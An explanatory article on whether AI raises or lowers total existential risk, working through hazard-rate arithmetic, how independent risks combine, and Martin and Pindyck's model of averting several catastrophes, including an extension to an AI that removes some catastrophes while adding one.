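# Multiple Catastrophes and Whether AI Raises or Lowers Total Existential Risk

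## Existential risk, hazard rates and what a net effect means

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. Many researchers fear that people could lose control of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and that humanity could go extinct as a result. AI could also raise or lower the odds of other disasters. For example, it might help a terrorist group make a pathogen, or help a laboratory produce a vaccine in time. Whether a world with AI is more dangerous than a world without it therefore depends on all these effects together, not only on the chance that AI itself destroys humanity. Economists and philosophers have built models to add them up.

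### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A risk is existential if it could end intelligent life from Earth early or permanently destroy most of its potential. Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have had, reaches it in a form whose flaws can't be fixed, or reaches it in good order but later ruins its prospects.

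Defining existential catastrophe as extinction has two problems. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must be dying out early. Some outcomes also seem about as bad even though people survive. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the whole world. But if a broader definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, people living just after such a takeover couldn't be sure that the regime would last, or therefore that an existential catastrophe had happened.

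Economic models need a simpler definition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. On this definition, all existential catastrophes are equally bad, and humanity can suffer at most one. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would not count. Comparing only survival chances leaves out two cases given in the EA Forum's *total existential risk* entry: a future of astronomical suffering would be worse than extinction, and a technology such as AI can add to existential risk while bringing humanity closer to what it might achieve.

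There are no statistics on an event that has never happened, so the probabilities in this field are degrees of belief, ideally those a reasonable observer would hold given the current evidence. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may hold a hungry lion. If you cannot tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe to enter, even if it is in fact empty.

### From a yearly hazard to a probability over a century

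The hazard rate, h, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at a given moment, provided that humanity has survived until then. The hazard summed over a period is the cumulative risk, X, which can exceed 1 and so is not itself a probability. The probability of surviving the whole period is e^(−X), and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of AI regulation, gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year produces a cumulative risk of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because the danger in later months matters only if humanity survived the earlier ones.

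At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, roughly the present-day figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, X over a century is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 percent, so the risk is 9.5 percent. At 1 percent a year, X is 1 and the risk over the century is 63 percent. Thorstad (2023) instead counts in whole periods in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If the risk in each of N periods is r, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For a yearly risk of 0.1 percent over a hundred years, this is also 9.5 percent.

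A constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. At 0.1 percent a year, the risk is 63 percent over a thousand years and 99.995 percent over ten thousand. Humanity can have a lasting chance of survival only if the hazard falls fast enough for X to stay finite. If the hazard began at 0.1 percent a year and halved every century, X would approach 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, and humanity would have an 82 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Thorstad, a sceptic about large claims for existential risk reduction, uses the same arithmetic to show that even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving another billion years at a constant risk requires a risk per century of no more than about two in a million.

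### How separate risks combine

Humanity gets through a century only if it survives every risk in it. If the risks are independent, the survival chances multiply, and

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where each p is the probability of one catastrophe. Risks of 10 and 5 percent make 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5 percent. The missing half point belongs to the futures in which both disasters would have struck, and humanity can be destroyed only once. Cumulative risks simply add, since e^(−X₁) × e^(−X₂) = e^(−(X₁+X₂)).

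People find it hard to reason about multiplying survival chances. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two threats, one that humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving and one with a 40 percent chance. Raising the first chance from 4 to 9 percent does more good than raising the second from 40 to 80, because the overall chance of survival becomes 3.6 percent (0.09 × 0.40) rather than 3.2 percent (0.04 × 0.80). In the experiments, a total of 2,072 participants divided a budget among imaginary threats. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. When each risk is only a few percent, multiplying makes little difference, and adding the risks gives nearly the right total.

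The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which is often doubtful. A war between great powers, for example, could make nuclear, biological and AI catastrophes all more likely. The total would be 10 percent if the 5 percent threat struck only in futures where the 10 percent threat would also have struck, and 15 percent if the two never struck in the same future. The formula gives 14.5 percent, near the top of that range, so it tends to overstate the total when several risks have a common cause.

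### AI as a cause and as an influence on other causes

AI can enter this calculation by adding another p or by changing the existing ones. The second does not require superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's response to one, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. Great-power war is a standard example. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose that AI already acts as such a factor. For example, they suggest that the perception of an AI arms race between states discourages cooperation and safety precautions and makes armed conflict more likely. They offer this as a hypothesis and deliberately leave out AI's benefits, so they do not estimate its net effect on existential risk.

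Others reach the opposite conclusion. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of arguments about AI risk, attributes one such argument to five speakers. The argument is that humanity already faces threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that advanced AI could neutralise them, and that AI is therefore more likely to save humanity from self-destruction than to cause it. This conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Even if AI could remove every other threat, we would still need to know how large those threats are compared with the one AI brings.

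Suppose the total existential risk over the century is 10 percent if nobody builds advanced AI. Suppose also that building it creates a 5 percent risk that AI destroys humanity directly, but reduces the risk from all other sources to 4 percent. The total is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8 percent, so AI lowers it by 1.2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 12 percent. If AI reduces the other risks only to 6 percent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.94 = 10.7 percent, so AI raises it.

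If AI itself poses a risk a, and the other risks total p without AI and q with it, then AI lowers the total risk only if (1 − a)(1 − q) is greater than 1 − p. In the example, where a is 5 percent and p is 10 percent, q must be below about 5.3 percent. AI therefore has to remove nearly half of the other risk just to keep the total from rising. If its own risk were above 10 percent, AI would raise the total even if it eliminated every other risk.

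An estimate of total existential risk must count each danger only once. Suppose a group uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone. We can count this under either AI or pandemics without changing the total. But if the figure for AI already includes such attacks, raising the figure for pandemics to include them counts them twice.

### Compared with what, and by when

The example compared AI with never having AI. Many practical proposals would instead build AI later, build it more slowly, or use it for other purposes. Whether AI raises or lowers total risk on net can depend on which of these alternatives it is compared with. The invented figures below cover five paths over the same century, in percent, with the effect of fast AI in percentage points.

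| Path | Risk from AI itself | Other risks | Total | Fast AI compared with this path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 5 | 4 | 8.8 | – |
| No AI ever | 0 | 10 | 10.0 | −1.2 |
| AI thirty years later | 2 | 6 | 7.9 | +0.9 |
| Slower AI | 4 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Fast AI, directed to protective uses | 5 | 2 | 6.9 | +1.9 |

Given these numbers, one person can correctly say that fast AI lowers existential risk and another that it raises it, even if they agree on all the facts.

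The literature also makes different comparisons. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares building AI sooner with building it later. Delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves humanity exposed to other risks for longer, so it lowers total risk only if another year of safety research removes more risk than another year of waiting adds. Gan compares AI at full speed with AI under regulation. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent under a policy that puts safety research first. Both paths end in the same powerful AI, so the difference between them doesn't show how risky a world that never builds it would be.

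The baseline risk under a halt to technology is above zero, because nuclear arsenals do not go away when research stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that if any risky technology already exists, standing still is not safe, and further development may lower the risk.

The time horizon can also reverse the sign. Suppose AI brings a single 5 percent risk at the start, usually called a transition risk, and then cuts the hazard from everything else from 0.1 percent a year to 0.04. After fifty years the total risk is 6.9 percent with AI and 4.9 percent without. After a century it is 8.7 percent with AI and 9.5 without, and after five centuries 22 and 39. The totals are equal at about 85 years. The reverse could also happen. An AI that suppressed pandemics for a generation but left behind a small permanent hazard of its own might lower total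 risk over fifty years and raise it over a thousand. Over an unlimited horizon the difference can vanish, because if the hazard stays above some fixed level above zero both with and without AI, humanity's chance of surviving for ever is zero in both cases.

Thorstad argues for looking at the risk in nearby centuries, because people alive now can do little about the hazard a thousand centuries away. That seems right for a vaccine stockpile, but less clearly so for AI if it could permanently change the hazard rate.

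### Consumption, risk aversion and time preference

Safety costs something, and societies pay for it out of consumption. Economic models of existential risk therefore need a measure of what consumption is worth, and the common choice is the utility function

u(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η),

where C is consumption per person and η is risk aversion. (At η = 1 the logarithm of C takes its place.) The higher η is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. The name comes from gambles. Offered an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption for good, a person with η = 1 is indifferent, and a person with a higher η refuses.

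If η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so a rich society has little reason to risk its survival for further growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner subtract 1 from the numerator of the utility function, which gives a utility of zero to death and to a life at C = 1, the level of consumption at which living is no better than being dead. The subtraction doesn't affect comparisons between two levels of consumption, but it matters when one of the outcomes is extinction. Without it, every life has negative utility when η is above 1, and death, at zero, would always be better. With the subtraction and η = 2, the function becomes 1 − 1/C. At C = 10 utility is 0.9, so further growth adds at most 0.1 a year, while extinction takes away 0.9. If η is 1 or below, utility rises without limit, and risking extinction for growth can look attractive.

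Time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare is discounted for being in the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 2 percent a year, along with η = 1.5, as central estimates from macroeconomics. At that rate, welfare a century from now has a weight of e^(−2), or about 14 percent of the weight of welfare today. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have about 90 percent.

Expected welfare is then the sum over all future dates t of e^(−ρt) × S(t) × u(C), where S(t) is the chance of surviving to that date. Under a constant hazard h, S(t) is e^(−ht), and the product of the two exponentials is e^(−(ρ+h)t), so a danger of extinction reduces the weight of the future just as impatience does. Discounting affects which path a society takes, because a planner who gives the next century little weight will spend little to protect it, but it does not change humanity's chance of survival along a given path.

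## Paying to avert several catastrophes at once

Governments usually compare the costs and benefits of preventing disasters one disaster at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that this method can lead to the wrong choice when several disasters are each large enough to change how much society consumes. Even if averting each one is worth more than it costs, averting all of them may not be the best choice. The catastrophes in their model make people poorer but leave humanity alive, so they are not existential. The model still gives exact rules for how the value of removing one danger depends on the others, and a small extension of it can be used to evaluate an AI that prevents some disasters and causes another.

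### Two catastrophes, each worth averting

In their simplest example, consumption is 1 today, and two catastrophes will certainly strike at a later date unless society averts them. Each halves consumption, so the two together leave a quarter. Risk aversion η is 2, there is no discounting, and utility in each period is −1/C. (Martin and Pindyck leave out the constant in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's utility function, which makes no difference as long as nobody dies.)

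If society does nothing, its welfare is −1 today and −4 later, or −5 in total. Averting one catastrophe changes the later figure to −2 and the total to −3, before society pays for it. Giving up a share w of consumption in both periods divides each utility by 1 − w. Society is willing to pay until the total falls back to −5, so 3/(1 − w) = 5 and its willingness to pay (WTP) is 0.40. Averting both catastrophes would bring the total to −2 before payment, and 2/(1 − w) = 5 gives a WTP of 0.60. If there were only one possible catastrophe, welfare without action would be −3 and the WTP to avert it would be 0.33.

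Now suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Averting either one alone is worth 40 percent, so both pass the usual test. Averting both raises welfare from −5 to −2/0.65² = −4.73, but averting only one raises it further, to −3/0.65 = −4.62. After society averts one, the other is the only catastrophe left, and averting it is worth 33 percent of remaining consumption, less than the 35 percent it costs.

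An analyst who ignored the second catastrophe from the start would make the opposite mistake. They would value averting the first at 33 percent, see that it costs 35 percent, and recommend doing nothing.

### Why background risk raises willingness to pay

Neither catastrophe makes the other more likely, but the second raises the value of averting the first from 0.33 to 0.40 because it makes people poorer when the first would strike. A catastrophe that takes a fixed share of consumption takes fewer goods from a poor society than from a rich one, but each lost good matters more to the poor society. If the share φ is small, a society with consumption C loses φC goods, each worth C^(−η) in welfare, so its total welfare loss is about φC^(1−η). When η is above 1, this loss is larger for a poorer society.

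In the example, halving consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers utility by 1, from −1 to −2, and halving it again to 0.25 lowers utility by 2. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), each halving would lower utility by the same amount, and the WTP to avert one catastrophe would be 0.29 whether or not the other existed. If η were below 1, a second catastrophe would make averting the first less valuable.

The effect also works in reverse. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a society considering an asteroid defence when a separate project removes the threat of catastrophic climate change. Deflecting an asteroid is as hard as before, but the society should now be willing to pay somewhat less for the defence.

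For the same reason, the WTP to avert two catastrophes is less than the sum of the WTPs to avert each alone. In the two-period example, society would pay 40 percent to avert either catastrophe alone but only 60 percent to avert both. Martin and Pindyck (2020) point out in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that, in their full model, the joint WTP must be less than w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂, which is a tighter limit. This is what society would give up if it paid the first share and then paid the second out of what remained, or 64 percent with the example's numbers.

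### Catastrophes that arrive at random

In the full model, consumption grows at a steady rate g, and catastrophes of each type i arrive at random, at an average rate of λᵢ a year. The arrivals follow a Poisson process, so the chance of one in the next year is always the same, however long it has been since the last. The arrival rate λ resembles the hazard rate h, except that the event can recur. Each catastrophe permanently multiplies consumption by e^(−φ), where φ is random, and growth then continues from the lower level.

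What matters about a catastrophe's severity is the average harm to utility:

m = E[e^((η−1)φ)] − 1,

where E stands for the average over all possible values of φ. At η = 2, a catastrophe that always halves consumption has an m of 1, because it doubles the size of a negative utility. One that always takes a tenth has an m of only 0.11. The product λm combines frequency and severity.

Martin and Pindyck's formula for expected welfare then comes down to

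welfare = −1 / ((η − 1)D), where D = ρ + (η − 1)g − Σλm.

The sum runs over all the types of catastrophe. A larger D means higher welfare, and each catastrophe subtracts its own λm from it. Averting one type for good puts its λm back. If society averts type i, the size of its negative welfare shrinks by a factor of 1 + Bᵢ, where

Bᵢ = λᵢmᵢ / D = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1.

This B is the benefit measured in utility, and w is the corresponding WTP. D is smaller when there are more background catastrophes, so B and w are larger.

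Martin and Pindyck treat the cost of averting a catastrophe as a permanent tax that takes a share τ of consumption. The cost in units of utility is K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1. A project considered alone passes the usual test if w > τ, or equivalently if B > K.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

Averting several types of catastrophe adds all their λm's back to D, so the B's add. The taxes work differently, because each takes a share of what the others have left. Society should therefore choose the set of projects with the highest value of

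(1 + ΣB) / Π(1 + K),

where Π means that the terms for all the chosen projects are multiplied together. Doing nothing has a score of 1.

Suppose society has already decided to avert catastrophe 1. Adding catastrophe 2 raises the score only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

Martin and Pindyck give an example with η = 3 in which averting the first catastrophe is worth 60 percent of consumption and costs 20 percent, while averting the second is worth 20 percent and costs 10 percent. Because B₁ is 5.25, B₂/K₂ would have to exceed 6.25, rather than the usual 1, to justify averting the second as well. It is only about 2.4. Averting both is worth 61.7 percent of consumption, so the second project adds only 1.7 points to the 60. That is about 4 percent of the remaining 40, which is less than the project's cost of 10 percent.

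Removing the first danger raises the hurdle for the second project, whatever the removal cost. Martin and Pindyck explain the higher hurdle partly by the consumption that society gives up to avert the first catastrophe, which makes a further sacrifice more painful. But the cost of the first project, K₁, does not appear in the condition. A poorer society suffers more from the second tax but also gains more from averting the second catastrophe, and with this utility function the two effects cancel exactly.

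Picking the best project, then adding the next best until nothing more is worth adding, can fail with only three catastrophes. In Martin and Pindyck's example, η is 2. Averting the first catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while averting each of the other two is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. The first project then has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and the others each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25.

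| Catastrophes averted | 1 + ΣB | Π(1 + K) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Second only | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| First and second | 2.6 | 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 2.2 | 1.5625 | 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |

Someone who chose catastrophes to avert one at a time would start with the first, add the second, and then stop, because adding the third lowers the score. The best choice is to avert the second and third but not the first. Together these two projects cost 36 percent of consumption, only slightly more than the first project alone, and their benefit is 1.2 instead of 1.

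There is no general shortcut for choosing which catastrophes to avert. Society can rule out any project that costs at least as much as it is worth, and if one worthwhile project has both the highest benefit and the lowest cost, society should carry it out. Otherwise, the only sure method is to compare every possible set of projects, and seven catastrophes give 128 sets. At very high risk aversion, the best choice is always to avert exactly one catastrophe.

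The problem also arises with small disasters. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of identical ones. Averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Under the usual test, society would avert them all, even if the list were so long that doing so left almost nothing to consume. The best number to avert is 17 if η is 2, nine if η is 3, and six if η is 4.

### Seven catastrophes with rough numbers

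Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven potential catastrophes, assuming that growth and time preference are both 2 percent a year. The table gives the willingness to pay (WTP) to avert each one, taking all the others into account.

| Catastrophe | Arrivals per 100 years | Average loss of consumption (%) | Cost (%) | WTP at η = 2 (%) | Avert at η = 2? | WTP at η = 4 (%) | Avert at η = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
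| Mega-virus | 2 | 17 | 2 | 15.9 | Yes | 30.9 | Yes |
| Climate | 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 4.8 | No | 18.0 | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8.6 | Yes | 14.1 | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4.7 | Yes | 7.9 | No |
| Floods | 17 | 1 | 2 | 6.1 | Yes | 9.6 | Yes |
| Storms | 14 | 1 | 2 | 5.1 | Yes | 8.2 | No |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | No | 2.0 | No |

Every project in the table is worth more than it costs at both levels of risk aversion. Yet at η = 2 society should avert only five of the seven catastrophes, leaving out climate and earthquakes. At η = 4 it should avert only four, including climate. A climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and higher risk aversion gives much more weight to severe losses. The WTP to avert it is almost the same as for bioterrorism at η = 2 and more than twice as high at η = 4.

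Background risk from the other six catastrophes accounts for much of these figures. If the mega-virus were the only threat, the WTP to avert it would be 12.5 percent at η = 2 and 14.5 percent at η = 4, using the same inputs. With the other six present, it is 15.9 and 30.9 percent respectively. At η = 2, the WTPs for averting each of the seven catastrophes alone add up to 46 percent, but society would pay only 34 percent to avert all seven together.

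Martin and Pindyck call their inputs speculative and largely illustrative. For nuclear terrorism, they found one estimate of about a 50 percent chance of an attack on the United States in ten years and others of around 5 percent. These imply arrival rates of 7 and 0.5 percent a year, which they averaged and rounded to 4. With the lower rate, the WTP at η = 2 would be about 1.1 percent, well below the cost of 3 percent, and nuclear terrorism would no longer be on the list of catastrophes worth averting. They assumed that bioterrorism is as likely as nuclear terrorism. They knew of no estimates of the cost of stopping a mega-virus, so they used their best guess, and they calculated the virus's severity by converting deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption.

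The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes are better supported. They are based on a study of 2,597 disasters in 196 countries between 1970 and 2008, but the average loss of 1 percent depends on an assumption that most of the smaller events had no lasting effect. Martin and Pindyck also left out nuclear war and asteroid impacts, so their account of the background risk is incomplete.

If society averted every catastrophe that passed the usual test, it would avert all seven. With the paper's inputs, this scores 1.27 at η = 2, against 1.28 for averting the best five, a difference equivalent to losing 0.9 percent of consumption for ever. At η = 4, the loss is 1.9 percent. These are large sums, but they are small beside the benefit of averting the mega-virus alone. According to the American Economic Association's summary, practitioners had not widely adopted the method by 2015, and a full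 account of every possible disaster might be prohibitively difficult. Getting the probabilities roughly right may matter more than finding the exact set of catastrophes to avert.

### When the usual test still works

The usual test gives the right answer with logarithmic utility. The logarithms of 1 − w then add up, as do the logarithms of 1 − τ, so society can judge each project separately by whether w is greater than τ. Most work in finance and macroeconomics puts η at 2 or higher. At η = 1.5, the value that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the best choice given the inputs for the seven catastrophes is to avert all of them except climate, which is close to the result of the usual test.

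Judging each project on its own also works if both costs and benefits are changes in the growth rate. Suppose averting a catastrophe slows growth by a small amount each year instead of taking a fixed share of consumption. The cost is then subtracted from g, just as the catastrophe's λm is subtracted from D, so whether a project is worthwhile doesn't depend on the others. Martin and Pindyck mention this case but think it a much less reasonable description of costs than a fixed share of consumption. That seems right for vaccine factories or container inspections, which take up a share of output each year. A policy that slowed the development of technology might fit the growth-rate case better.

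The usual cost-benefit test works better for small projects, provided there are few of them. Martin and Pindyck drew random costs and benefits of up to half of consumption for eight catastrophes, and the test picked the right set to avert only when η was about 1.1 or less. In the working-paper version, Martin and Pindyck (2014) divided all the costs and benefits by ten, and the test then worked up to an η of about 2.2.

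### Policies that affect several catastrophes

Few policies remove a danger completely, and many affect more than one. The model can handle both cases because a Poisson process can be split. If a policy stops a share p of a catastrophe's arrivals, those arrivals can be treated as a separate type of catastrophe, with arrival rate pλ, that the policy averts entirely. The benefit is then pB, so halving the arrival rate gives half the benefit, but the WTP for it is more than half the WTP for eliminating the catastrophe. At η = 4, society would pay 31 percent of consumption to eliminate the mega-virus and 21 percent to halve its arrival rate.

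A policy that acts on several catastrophes has a benefit of ΣpB, but society pays for it only once. This can change which catastrophes are worth averting. Martin and Pindyck's cost estimates for nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism both include more surveillance and intelligence work, and some of that work would presumably help avert both. In their table, bioterrorism is not worth averting at η = 4 for an extra 3 percent of consumption, but it would be if the shared work brought the extra cost below about 1.9 percent.

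Martin and Pindyck also apply the model to "bonanzas", projects such as basic research that make good events more likely. The same formulas hold, with consumption jumping up instead of down. They do not consider a project that makes some catastrophes rarer but creates a new one.

### An AI that removes some catastrophes and adds one

AI could be such a project. The following calculation is an extension of Martin and Pindyck's model and does not appear in their paper.

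Suppose AI removes a share p of the arrivals of certain catastrophes, with p differing from one to the next, and adds a new catastrophe with arrival rate λ_AI and severity m_AI. Leave aside the cost of AI and its effect on growth. Then D rises by the sum of the pλm's that AI removes and falls by the λm that it adds, so AI raises welfare if

Σ p·λ·m > λ_AI·m_AI.

This condition does not depend on time preference or on the catastrophes that AI does not affect. Both change the size of the gain or loss, but not whether it is a gain. A catastrophe that AI makes more frequent is a negative term in the sum.

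To put numbers into the condition, we need to know how severe the catastrophes could be as well as their average severity. For their seven catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck assume that the chance of having less than a fraction z of consumption left is z^β, where a lower β means a more severe catastrophe. The average loss is then 1/(β + 1), and m is (η − 1)/(β − η + 1).

Suppose AI cuts the arrival rate of the mega-virus (β = 5) from 2 percent to 1 percent a year but adds a catastrophe with β = 2, which destroys a third of consumption on average. At η = 2, m is 0.25 for the virus and 1 for the AI catastrophe. The benefit is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so AI raises welfare only if its own catastrophe arrives at a rate below 0.25 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one AI catastrophe in a century is 22 percent.

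| Risk aversion η | m for the mega-virus | m for the AI catastrophe | Break-even AI arrival rate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 2.9 | 0.61 | 19 | 0.03 |

If only average losses mattered, the break-even rate would be 0.5 percent a year, because an AI catastrophe destroys twice as much on average as a mega-virus. The rates in the table are lower because risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. As η approaches 3, the break-even rate falls to zero, and no AI of this kind would be acceptable, however rare its catastrophe.

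This result depends on the far tail of the distribution. With β = 2, one AI catastrophe in a hundred leaves less than a tenth of consumption, and one in ten thousand leaves less than a hundredth. At η = 3, these rare cases make the average loss of utility infinite. If an AI catastrophe always destroyed exactly a third of consumption, the break-even rate would be 0.5 percent a year at η = 2 and 0.53 percent at η = 3. Two people who agree on how often an AI catastrophe would happen and how bad it would be on average could therefore still disagree about whether to build the AI, if only one of them thinks a near-total loss is possible.

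The break-even rate is also no more reliable than the estimate for the virus. In a later high-risk scenario for pandemics, Martin and Pindyck double the arrival rate to 4 percent a year, which would double every rate in the last column. Including other dangers changes the break-even rate less. At η = 2, it would rise from 0.25 to 0.31 percent a year if the AI also halved the rate of bioterrorism, and fall to 0.19 percent if the AI raised that rate by half.

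Leaving growth out of the condition makes a large difference to whether AI raises welfare. An increase of Δg in the growth rate would add (η − 1)Δg to the left side. At η = 2, an extra quarter of a percentage point of growth a year would count as much as halving the mega-virus rate. An AI could therefore raise welfare in this model while making catastrophes more frequent and more severe, whereas the condition without growth only compares dangers with each other.

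As in Martin and Pindyck's model, where society acts only once, the calculation also assumes that AI changes all the arrival rates at once and that they then stay fixed. Tsur and Zemel (2016), in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, let the rate depend on something that policy can change gradually, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air or the state of medical knowledge. For a single threat, they find that the best long-run policy may be to eliminate the danger, reduce it partly, or ignore it. Eliminating it becomes more attractive as the damage grows and less attractive as people discount the future more heavily. If an AI catastrophe became less likely as researchers learned more, a single break-even rate could not describe the risk, and the calculation would need a model of this kind.

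### Why the model cannot hold extinction

Extinction is hard to treat as just the limiting case, a catastrophe that destroys all consumption, because at η = 2 this makes m infinite and the break-even arrival rate zero. A catastrophe that always destroys 99 percent of consumption has an m of 99. In the example above, the break-even rate for such an AI catastrophe would be about one in 40,000 years. If it destroyed 99.99 percent, the rate would be one in 4 million years.

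This happens whenever η is 1 or higher, because utility then falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Any chance of losing everything, however small, makes expected welfare minus infinity. The model could not rank two paths with different risks of extinction, because expected welfare would be minus infinity whether the risk was 50 percent or 1 percent. Since the world without AI also has some risk of extinction, AI could not raise or lower expected welfare in the model.

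Martin and Pindyck avoid this by requiring β to be greater than η − 1 for every catastrophe, which rules out distributions with too much weight near total loss. In their table, climate has a β of 4, so expected welfare is undefined if η is 5 or more. Even without total losses, catastrophes that are too frequent or too severe can bring D down to zero, and welfare again becomes minus infinity. Tsur and Zemel face the same limit.

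*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth under advanced AI, calculates willingness to pay to avoid AI extinction only for logarithmic utility. At higher risk aversion, the planner in its model would either prefer not to build the AI or give up almost all consumption to remove the risk.

Adding a constant to utility, so that an ordinary life is better than death, does not solve the problem by itself, because utility at zero consumption would still be minus infinity. The sequence of events in the model is also wrong for extinction. In the model, consumption starts to grow again after each catastrophe and the same catastrophe can return, but extinction happens only once and leaves nobody to recover or suffer the next disaster.

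A model of extinction therefore has to distinguish being dead from being extremely poor. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture, does this with a survival term. The average of this term is S(t), the chance of survival in the formula for expected welfare. If extinction occurs, society loses all the welfare it would have had from that date on. This loss is finite as long as the discounted value of the future is finite.

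## How one extinction risk changes the value of removing another

Other dangers make it less valuable to avert a catastrophe that would kill everyone. For example, stopping a pandemic that would kill everyone achieves less if a nuclear war is likely to kill everyone a few decades later. But if a catastrophe would leave survivors, other dangers can make it more valuable to avert, because those dangers would make the survivors poorer.

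### Why safeguards against extinction reinforce each other

If humanity has a constant welfare of u a year until it goes extinct, and the total extinction hazard h is also constant, the expected discounted value of the future is u/(ρ + h), where ρ is the rate of time preference. Suppose ρ is 1 percent a year and there are two independent threats, each with a hazard of 1 percent a year.

| Threats remaining | ρ + h (% a year) | Value of the future |
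|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 33u |
| One | 2 | 50u |
| None | 1 | 100u |

Removing the first threat gains 17u and removing the second gains 50u, although the threats are identical. The first removal gains less because the other threat may still destroy humanity soon afterwards, whereas no further danger remains after the second.

More generally, if the other hazards add up to b, removing a hazard a gains

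a·u / ((ρ + b)(ρ + a + b)),

which falls as b rises. In Martin and Pindyck's formula for consumption catastrophes, each catastrophe makes the denominator D smaller. Here each threat makes the denominator larger, so the interdependence changes sign.

The usual test, which judges projects one at a time, can therefore reject too many projects, whereas it approves too many in the consumption model, where benefits add and costs multiply. Suppose that removing either extinction threat reduces annual welfare by 40 percent for ever. Removing one leaves a future worth 0.6 × 50u = 30u, less than the 33u from doing nothing, so the usual test rejects both projects. Removing both leaves 0.6 × 0.6 × 100u = 36u, so society should carry out both.

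How much one extinction risk lowers the value of removing another depends on the rate of time preference, ρ. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year lowers the value of removing another, much smaller hazard by about 9 percent if ρ is 2 percent a year, and by 75 percent if ρ is 0.1 percent. The effect is smaller when ρ is higher because an impatient society gives little weight to the distant years that it may not survive to reach.

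Health economists describe the same pattern in individual lives. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that a programme against one disease can also reduce deaths from others. An early version, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, explains that people gain more from protecting themselves against one cause of death if they are likely to survive the rest. Similarly, a society that had removed one extinction threat would have more reason to spend money on preventing the next.

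### Catastrophes that kill some people

Many catastrophes would kill only some people. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck add to their model a pandemic that kills a random share of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. A separate economic catastrophe reduces everyone's consumption but kills nobody.

To compare the two, Martin and Pindyck use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which measures how much money people will give up for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. Estimates of the VSL range from three to ten times a person's lifetime consumption. Martin and Pindyck set this multiple, s, to 7.

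They then ask what fall in consumption would reduce a living person's utility by as much as death does. The person would have to be left with a fraction

ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η))

of their consumption. With s = 7 and η = 2, ε is one eighth, so a death counts the same as losing 87.5 percent of consumption. Killing 5 percent of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, then does as much harm as cutting everyone's consumption by 26 percent.

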